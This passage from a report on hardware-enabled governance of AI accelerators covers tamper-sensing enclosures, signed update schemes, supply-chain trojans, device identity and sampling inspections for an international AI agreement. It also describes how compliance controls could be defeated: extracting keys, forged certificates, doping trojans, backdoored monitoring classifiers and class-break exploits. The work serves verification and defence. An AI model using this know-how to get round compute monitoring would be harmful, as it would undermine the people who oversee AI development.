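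This protection disappears if the guarantee processor is a separate chip. The owner could destroy the cheap guarantee processor to extract its key, then use an ordinary computer to sign reports with that key while the expensive accelerator kept working. If the guarantee processor is part of the accelerator's silicon, a destructive attack on one also destroys the other.

### Getting 1,200 watts out of a sealed box

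Existing enclosures protect devices that produce little heat. The 4758 was a PCI card, and the PCI standard allows a card at most 25 watts. Nvidia's B200 can produce 1,200 watts, according to Petrie and Aarne, and that heat has to cross the security boundary.

One option is to put the mesh between the chip and its cooler. The temperature difference across a layer is

Δ*T* = *P* *d* / (*κ* *A*)

where *P* is the power, *d* the thickness, *κ* the thermal conductivity and *A* the area. Suppose the chip measures 16 square centimetres and the mesh is in a plastic foil 0.1 millimetres thick, with a conductivity of 0.2 watts per metre per degree. Moving 1,200 watts through the foil would take a difference of 375°C, which would destroy the chip. A layer of silicon of the same thickness conducts about 750 times better and would add only half a degree. A mesh here would therefore have to be on silicon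 or a similar material, which existing plastic covers are not.

The alternative is to enclose the cooler as well and let air or liquid cross the boundary. An air-cooled chip at this power needs about 66 litres of air a second if the air warms by 15°C, so the enclosure needs large openings. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling these openings with metal-coated foam, which would block any straight path for a probe, and using radio sensing to detect changes to the foam. Götte and Scheuermann's spinning mesh also lets air through, but it would be awkward to fit around a server with many cables.

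Water carries heat much better. About 1.7 litres a minute, flowing through two narrow pipes, could cool one chip if the water warms by 10°C, but a tool might still enter through a pipe. Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing a loop of coolant inside the enclosure and passing its heat to outside water through a heat exchanger in the wall. The exchanger would need its own tamper detection, and the sealed loop would need a pump that rarely fails.

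Heat and movement also make tampering harder to detect. An accelerator's temperature changes sharply as jobs start and stop, which alters resistance, capacitance and radio reflections. The fans and coolant also move. Staat and colleagues' radio sensor was much less sensitive in a running server than under ideal conditions, and a server full of accelerators would probably be a harder environment still.

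### Chip, board, tray or rack

A larger enclosure is easier to fit around existing hardware but more likely to contain something that needs repair. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. If each involved a different GPU, that is a fault rate of about 6% a year. The table applies this rate to Nvidia's NVL72 system, which has four GPUs in a tray and 72 in a rack. It assumes that faults are independent and, pessimistically, that every fault needs a repair.

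| Boundary | GPUs inside | Chance of a GPU fault within a year | What has to cross it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip package | 1 | 6% | Heat, power, all links | The mesh must be very thin and conduct heat well |
| Board | 1 | 6% | Coolant or air, power, all links | Needs a new design for each type of board |
| Tray | 4 | 22% | Coolant or air, power, links to other trays | One breach exposes four GPUs |
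| Rack | 72 | 99% | Coolant, power, network cables | Almost certain to need repair, and one breach exposes 72 GPUs |

A chip-level enclosure never needs opening for repairs, because the owner would replace a faulty chip whole. The manufacturer can also seal it before the chip passes through other companies. Petrie and Aarne expect tampering with it would probably take an advanced tool such as a focused ion beam (FIB). But the enclosure doesn't protect the board, so sensitive data needs encryption before it leaves the chip.

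A rack-level enclosure contains the fast links between GPUs. By Petrie and Aarne's earlier estimates, this would avoid using 3% of computing power to encrypt those links, leaving only the 0.5% used to encrypt network traffic. Racks also have fairly standard dimensions, so one enclosure could fit several generations of hardware.

Spare GPUs could reduce the repair problem, much as solid-state drives include spare memory. At a 6% annual fault rate, a rack of 72 GPUs would average 4.3 faults a year. If it could lose eight GPUs and still do its job, it would have about a 97% chance of staying sealed for a year. That requires buying 12.5% more GPUs at the start than the job needs, and the proportion rises the longer the rack must stay sealed. Petrie and Aarne note that spares suit NVL72, where the GPUs connect through central switches, better than Google's TPUs, which pass data along a grid and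 have trouble routing it around a failed chip.

Two layers of enclosure look more practical than any single one. A chip-level enclosure could protect the keys, weights and guarantee processor, while a tamper-evident tray or rack could keep tools away from the chip. Technicians could then open the outer layer for supervised repairs without exposing the keys or weights.

### False alarms across 10,000 accelerators

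Neither IBM's published results nor the prototypes give a false-alarm rate for accelerators, so any estimate has to assume one. If 10,000 accelerators each had their own enclosure, with a 1% chance per enclosure of a false alarm in a year, the owner could expect 100 false alarms a year, or about two a week.

If an alarm permanently disables the accelerator and a replacement costs $40,000, the losses come to $4 million a year, or 1% of the hardware's value. Over four years the loss is 4%, which exceeds the 1–2% that Petrie and Aarne treat as a significant burden, so false alarms alone could make the enclosure unacceptable. Keeping the four-year loss to 1% would require no more than one false alarm per enclosure in 400 years.

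The sensors would have to be extremely reliable to achieve even the assumed 1%. A circuit that checks its mesh 100 times a second makes about 3.2 billion checks a year, so no more than about one check in 300 billion could produce a false alarm. Requiring several abnormal readings in a row would filter out brief electrical noise but slow the response. Requiring two different sensors to agree would also help, but an attacker could then prevent the alarm by fooling only one of them.

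Putting 72 accelerators in each enclosure would not reduce the expected loss. At the same 1% annual false-alarm rate per enclosure, 139 racks would have about 1.4 false alarms a year, but each one would disable 72 accelerators, so the owner would still lose about 100 accelerators a year. A cooling failure could be worse, because it might trigger every enclosure in a building at once.

Most alarms would also be false. If owners attacked one enclosure a year and the sensors detected it, inspectors would have to explain 101 alarms, 100 of them false, and the cheating owner could blame the real one on the weather.

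The device could respond in stages to limit the damage. An unusual temperature might make it erase its working keys and stop the accelerator until the authority had inspected the enclosure and installed new keys, so the owner would lose days of use rather than the hardware. But a reversible stop is risky once the walls are open, because an attacker could use those days to bypass it, so several broken tracks in the mesh, or one broken track together with a change in the radio pattern, should trigger permanent disablement immediately.

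## Signing keys, manufacture, updates and inspection

Hashes, fuses and enclosures keep out unapproved weights but allow any replacement that the authority has signed. How fixed the weights are therefore depends on the rule for replacing them. Anyone who controls enough signing keys can change what every compliance device reports without opening an enclosure.

### An update that needs two signatures out of three

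In the flexHEG design, a device accepts an update only if at least *k* of *n* named parties have signed it. Suppose governments A, B and C each hold one key, and any two of them can approve an update. B discovers that owners can disguise training by pausing it at irregular intervals, and it trains a corrected classifier. The update could then go through these steps:

1. B sends A and C the new weights, evidence of the flaw, and a manifest with the root hash of the weights, version number 8, an activation date and an expiry date.
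2. A and C build the firmware from its source code, check that they get the hash in the manifest, and test the classifier on workloads that B has never seen.
3. A and B sign the manifest. C objects and does not sign.
4. Each device checks the two signatures and confirms that version 8 is not below its stored minimum.
5. On the activation date, the device starts with the new weights. If the start succeeds, it raises its minimum version to 8.
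6. Verifiers add the new root hash to their reference values and, after a grace period, stop accepting the old one.

Petrie and Aarne give sample code for counting the signatures. It ignores unknown signers and repeated signatures, so B cannot approve its own update by signing twice.

Review is the weakest step, because engineers can read source code but cannot work out a classifier's behaviour from its weights. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no practical amount of testing its answers will reveal. B could use such a backdoor to get its training runs classified as inference. A and C could guard against this by repeating the training from agreed code and data and comparing hashes of the resulting weights. This requires training to give identical results every time, and A and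 C would still have to check the data.

The shared activation date also prevents states from cheating by delaying their updates. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, the flexHEG report on international security, point out that devices with anti-rollback cannot return to old rules. Without a shared date, a state could therefore wait until its rivals had updated, and for a while only that state could break the new rule. A fixed date requires a reliable clock in each device. Petrie and Aarne consider counting processor cycles instead, but an owner could then leave a device idle to save up permitted use of the old version.

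### Theft, deadlock and coercion

Requiring more signatures makes it harder to forge an update but easier to block one. The table assumes that thieves have a 1% chance of stealing any given key in a year, that each government has a 10% chance of refusing a sound update, and that these events are independent.

| Signatures required | Chance that thieves get enough keys | Chance that a sound update fails |
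|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0001% | 27.1% |

Governments do not act independently, so a two-of-three rule may be a worse compromise than these figures suggest. If A and B are allies, they can pass any update without C's consent. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason. In their basic scheme, every approver has to sign a change to the rules.

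Updates in flexHEG expire to stop owners from keeping old rules. This makes a veto dangerous, because every device locks down if the approvers cannot agree on a replacement. An approver that had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign and disable everyone else's chips. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a majority of approvers extend the current version without changing it.

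Extensions also create a loophole. If one signature were enough, a state could publicly agree to a stricter update, then secretly sign an extension of the old version for a hidden data centre. The devices there could not detect that a newer version existed. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs, so that the approver could not issue two conflicting versions. They leave the details to future research. The approver would also have to show that no other copy of the key existed.

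Another option is a baseline ruleset, a restrictive set of permissions that a device returns to when its update expires. Owners could then keep running small jobs during a deadlock. But nobody could revoke the baseline. Petrie and Aarne note that any security flaw in it would therefore remain unless owners agreed to a patch.

Petrie and Aarne also suggest requiring different numbers of signatures for different updates, such as a smaller majority for changing a parameter file within an agreed range. A smaller majority is suitable for changing a reporting threshold but not a classifier's weights, since changing a single bit of one weight can bias every verdict. An update to the weights should need as many signatures as a change to the written rules. Changing the list of approvers should need every approver's signature, because approvers A and B could otherwise vote to remove C.

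These thresholds don't help if one government can pressure enough signers to meet them. Three companies in the same country count as three signers in the firmware but may have to obey the same secret order. Signers should therefore be in different jurisdictions. Each should keep its key offline, in hardware that requires several officials to act together, so that nobody can get an update approved by threatening one person.

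### Whether to allow updates at all

The case for updates is that the first classifier will almost certainly make mistakes, which would otherwise last as long as the hardware. Its developers may have mislabelled some workloads, owners will learn to disguise others, and new chips and training methods will produce patterns that were not in its training data.

The case against updates is that they give an attacker a way to change every device at once. A state that signs a treaty also wants to know what it has agreed to, but updates could let a majority later turn a tool for detecting large training runs into one that slows a rival's chips. If nobody can replace the weights, an attacker has no update key to steal and no official to coerce into approving an update.

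Aarne and Petrie describe a compromise called a ratchet, in which rules can only become more permissive. The simplest way to create one is to make updates voluntary, since owners will install only those that give them more freedom. States would not have to fear stricter rules later. But owners would also decline updates that close loopholes, and closing loopholes is the main reason to update a classifier.

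Updatable weights with a high threshold seem the better choice for a classifier that faces determined owners. Permanent weights make more sense if the task is narrow and unlikely to change, or if the parties trust each other too little to ever agree on an update.

### How a device gets its identity

A signed report is useful only if the verifier knows that the signing key belongs to a genuine device. The manufacturer establishes this in the factory. Each chip receives a secret, usually stored in its fuses, and derives a key pair from it. The factory then reads out the public key and signs a certificate that links the key to the chip's identity number.

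The secret can come from the chip's own random number generator or from outside the chip, in which case the factory may keep a copy. Under the original SGX scheme, Intel generated each processor's provisioning secret at a dedicated facility and kept a database of these secrets. An intruder who copied a database of signing keys could impersonate every device in it. Generating the secret inside the chip, with no command to read it out, is safer but requires a sound random number generator.

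A dishonest factory could cheat more easily by making 10,000 devices but issuing 10,001 certificates, with the extra one for a key stored on an ordinary computer. The holder of that key could sign any report without owning a compliance device, and every verifier would accept it. To make this harder, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring production publish its own table of device keys, so that outsiders can compare the tables and look for a key that appears in only one. The monitors would have to watch the keys being read from the chips, because a table copied from the factory's list would include the false key.

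### What a designer, foundry or packager could insert

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits, and the kind of supply-chain attack that Ansari fears most from states.

A designer could add a hidden command that opens the debug port, or make the hash comparison succeed whenever a certain value appears in the input. Subtle weaknesses are harder to spot than extra commands. Aarne and Petrie cite speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Dual_EC_DRBG is a random number generator, and a compliance device that used predictable random numbers for its signatures would expose its private key.

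A foundry, the factory that makes the silicon, can alter a chip after the designers have finished. In 2016 Kaiyuan Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan built a chip with a trojan about as small as a single logic gate. Its capacitor collected charge from a nearby wire, and after a rare pattern of activity on that wire, the trojan gave the attacker's program full privileges. Ordinary testing would be very unlikely to produce the pattern.

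Some trojans add no parts. Georg Becker and colleagues showed in 2013 that a foundry could weaken a random number generator like Intel's by changing only the doping, the traces of other elements that determine how silicon conducts. The wiring would look correct and the output would pass standard tests. An attacker who knew about the change would have to try about 4 billion (2³²) possibilities instead of 2¹²⁸.

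The packaging company joins the chips and seals them. It could leave a tamper sensor unconnected, or put a small extra chip between the guarantee processor and the accelerator to alter the messages between them. If it also installs the device secrets, it could copy them.

### How far outsiders can check

An open design lets every party search for deliberate flaws, but it does not show that the foundry followed the design. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose comparing the published design with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. Endres Puschner and colleagues tested this method in 2023 on four chips made with different processes. They introduced 40 small differences between the design files and the chips, and found 37 of them using an electron microscope and image analysis. The three they missed were all on the chip with the smallest features, made with a 28-nanometre process.

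A guarantee processor made with a much coarser, older process than leading AI chips use would be easier to inspect, but it would have to be a separate chip, which an owner could sacrifice to extract its key. Designers would have to choose between these risks or put both chips inside an enclosure strong enough to prevent the extraction.

Imaging destroys the chip, so inspectors can check only a sample. Aarne and Petrie suggest sampling about one device in 1,000. If a production run contained 1,000 compromised devices, this would give a 63% chance of selecting at least one. (Their footnote describes this figure as the chance of selecting none, but their formula gives the chance of selecting at least one.) The chance would be about 95% with 3,000 compromised devices and about 1% with ten.

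Aarne and Petrie propose assigning finished devices to customers at random, so that an attacker who had compromised ten devices in a run of 100,000 could not arrange to buy them. They also propose sending chips to randomly chosen testing facilities that are independent of the manufacturer, and having representatives of each bloc watch the production line.

An FPGA makes it harder to target a trojan at a specific function, because the foundry makes a regular grid of circuits and does not know which part will later compare hashes or hold a key. Petrie and Aarne add that the FPGA's uniform structure may be easier to inspect, and that the authority could load different but equivalent configurations onto different devices. However, the configuration file then needs as much protection as the firmware.

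Processors from several makers can check one another's outputs. Petrie and Aarne suggest running the same instructions on three processors and taking the majority output, so that one compromised processor cannot change the result. Aarne and Petrie describe a version for two rival blocs, in which the device locks down unless both blocs' processors give the same output. Either bloc could then sabotage the other's accelerators by making its own processor give a different output. Neural networks run this way also need integer arithmetic or strict rounding rules, because different processors can round the same calculation differently and cause false mismatches.

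This redundancy might double the cost of the security hardware, for example from 5% to 10% of the cost of the chip in Aarne and Petrie's illustration. The component that compares the outputs still needs an enclosure that all sides trust. Voting also does not protect against a bug in firmware that all the processors share.

### What SL5 asks of suppliers

AI companies that want to protect their own models have similar concerns about their suppliers. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues asks them to write security features into their contracts for AI accelerators. The list includes:

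- a root of trust with an identity key installed during manufacture, and the ability to attest to what the chip has loaded
- memory isolation that the accelerator controls itself, so that the host computer cannot switch it off
- encrypted links between accelerators, and a check that only authorised code runs
- tamper protection wherever sensitive data is unencrypted, including the compute cores.

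Buyers have to negotiate these features before tapeout, when designers send the finished design to the foundry, because nobody can add them to the silicon later. Thiergart and colleagues note that current products fall short. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation and code checks depend on the CPU's trusted execution environment (TEE).

Under the draft, suppliers should also use anti-tamper measures during design, manufacture and integration, screen the people who develop critical components, and pass the same requirements on to their subcontractors. Buyers should use more than one supplier where possible. They should test a sample of accelerators before accepting delivery, to confirm that the host cannot access isolated memory, the attestation is valid and the chip rejects unsigned firmware. They should also inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically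 afterwards, with methods such as X-rays.

These tests would catch a missing or broken feature, but probably not a trojan that activates only on a secret trigger. The SL5 draft was also written for a buyer who wants the security to work. In a compliance scheme, the buyer may prefer a defective device, so the outside authority would have to choose the sample and carry out the tests. The draft is preliminary, and its drafters are aiming for 2028 or 2029.

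### What each party still has to trust

The parties to an international agreement would have to trust different things. A state that buys its chips abroad has to trust that the chips nobody imaged match the ones that were imaged, and that the maker has no hidden way to disable them. The state that makes the chips has to trust that its customers have not found a way through the enclosure. Smaller states outside the main blocs can rely on the blocs to check each other, but Aarne and Petrie note that this works only if the blocs do not collude.

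Each party would have to trust that no other party had found a flaw and kept it secret, which no inspection of the hardware can rule out. Each would also have to trust that enough approvers would refuse a harmful update, that the cryptography was sound, and that nobody had a large undeclared stock of chips.

### Class breaks and revocation

The danger of a secret flaw depends on whether the attacker has to pay again for each device. Suppose a bug in the code that loads weights costs $5 million to find and nothing to reuse, while opening an enclosure costs $5,000 per device. For 1,000 devices, either attack costs $5 million. For 100,000 devices, the bug still costs $5 million, while opening the enclosures costs $500 million.

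A class break may also leave no marks, and an owner could use a boot ROM bug or a stolen shared key on every device in a single night. Opening the enclosures could take months, with a risk of discovery throughout. Aarne and Petrie argue that the possibility of a class break could make states reluctant to accept devices that enforce rules. A state that found such a flaw could free its own chips from the agreement while its rivals' chips remained bound by it.

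Revocation means telling devices or verifiers to stop trusting a key, a version or a whole type of device. How much it can repair depends on what has failed.

| What has failed | Response | Devices already in the field |
|---|---|---|
| One party's update key | The other parties sign an update that replaces it | Keep working, but are exposed until they update |
| A version of the weights | Raise the minimum version and withdraw the old reference value | Fail attestation until they update |
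| One device's attestation key | Verifiers reject that key | One device needs inspection and a new key, or replacement |
| Updatable firmware | Patch it and issue new attestation keys | Recover if their root secrets did not leak |
| The boot ROM, or a root secret that every device shares | Verifiers stop trusting the whole generation | Need replacement or constant inspection |

The last row is the hardest case for a treaty to handle. If 10,000 accelerators cost $40,000 each, rejecting them all would make $400 million of equipment unusable for declared work, most of it owned by people who had done nothing wrong. If verifiers kept accepting the devices, they could place little trust in the devices' reports. The parties should agree on a response in advance, such as a fixed period during which inspectors guard the affected machines while the owners replace them.

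A revoked device will also keep computing unless its accelerator needs a current licence to run, although verifiers will no longer trust the device.

### AI and the cost of finding flaws

If AI systems make logical flaws easier to find, they will also make class breaks easier. But they can help designers find those flaws before attackers do. Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, survey this defensive use and try it on NVDLA, an open-source AI accelerator from Nvidia.

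An automated system based on language models examined the module that receives configuration requests and passes them to the rest of the accelerator. The system listed what needed protection, described a possible attack and wrote tests for that attack. In simulation, 30 of 31 test requests reached internal units without any check on who had sent them. The remaining request went to an unused address.

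This finding is useful but limited. Hasan and colleagues examined the module alone, and a complete chip might block such requests before they reach it. They also warn that language models can report flaws that don't exist, so engineers have to confirm the results by simulation or proof. They did not measure how much time the system saved or how many real flaws it missed.

Attackers can use similar tools, as the Gemini-assisted review of Intel TDX and the Claude-assisted attack on the RP2350 suggest, although neither was the work of AI alone.

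Defenders have the advantage before manufacture, because they have the full design, can simulate any part of it and can fix the flaws they find. After tapeout the advantage moves to the attacker, because the boot ROM stays the same while AI systems improve. A chip designed with the tools of 2026 may still be in use in 2031, when its owner can search it for flaws with much better tools. This strengthens the case for a small boot ROM.

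Patches also help attackers, who can compare the old and new firmware to find the flaw that was repaired. AI could shorten that work from weeks to hours. If owners have three months to install an update, they may have nearly three months to exploit the flaw on devices they have not yet updated. Security patches should therefore have much shorter deadlines than ordinary updates.

### Inspecting a sample

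Ansari would settle for an enclosure that leaves evidence of an attack, because no manufacturer can promise that an enclosure will withstand attacks by a state for years. Tamper-evident enclosures are also easier to build than ones that disable the chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods to data centre accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years, and they aim for a design ready to deploy within one to three years.

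Inspectors do not have to examine every device. If a fraction *f* of a large stock has been altered and they examine *m* units at random, the chance of finding at least one altered unit is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*

If 5% of the stock is altered, inspecting 60 randomly chosen accelerators gives a 95% chance of finding at least one altered unit. If 1% is altered, inspectors need to check 299 for the same chance. The size of the stock hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 299 inspections work about as well for a million accelerators as for 100,000.

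These numbers assume that inspectors recognise every altered unit they examine. If they recognise only some, the sample has to grow.

| Share of stock altered | Inspectors recognise all | Inspectors recognise half | Inspectors recognise one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 598 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |

Even this table's figures are too favourable, because they assume that each failure to recognise an alteration is a matter of chance. If the owner's method leaves no trace that inspectors know how to look for, they will miss the alteration in every unit they examine. Ansari rates on-site inspection as possible today, but also cites Miles Brundage and colleagues, who say the highest levels of AI auditing, which include destructive tests of hardware, are not yet feasible. Finding a careful alteration inside a chip package would probably require such tests.

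The inspectors also have to choose the units themselves and reach them before the owner can swap them. Aarne and Petrie propose a registry of every device and its location, backed by cameras and logs of when each device was switched off. An owner would have to explain any gaps. Failed devices would go to a trusted facility for destruction, so an owner could not report a device as broken and then use it elsewhere.

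A registry covers only declared chips, and many might be missing from it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from Epoch AI, which could not trace 4.5 million of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide to a specific company. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of those to China as a whole. Many of the rest probably belong to ordinary smaller firms, but sampling registered devices would not reveal a hidden data centre.

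Sampling works best for rules that an owner can break only with many altered devices, such as a limit on large training runs. In a stock of 100,000 accelerators, 1% is 1,000 chips, far fewer than the 16,384 that Meta used to train Llama 3. Sampling works less well against theft of a governed model, which may require breaking into only one device. Inspectors would probably never select that device, and finding it later would not undo the theft.

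Inspection also deters only a party that minds being caught. Aarne and Petrie explore this with a simple model of two rival powers. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each, winning an AI race is worth *U*, and losing or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If a race ends in catastrophe with probability *D*, and the first to cheat otherwise wins with probability *W*, cheating pays when

*U* (1 − *D*) *W* > 1

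With *U* = 1.5 and *D* = 0.1, a state would need a 74% chance of winning before cheating was worthwhile. Fast detection lets the rival respond, which keeps that chance closer to 50%. But if winning is worth twice as much as keeping the agreement, the threshold falls to 56%, and even a small head start could make cheating worthwhile. The model is crude, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, and nobody can measure these values.

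A government that decides to cheat openly can expel the inspectors and keep using the chips. Only a device that disables its accelerator would prevent this, and many states may refuse to install one. Ansari notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency works with the consent of its members and cannot shut down a reactor remotely.
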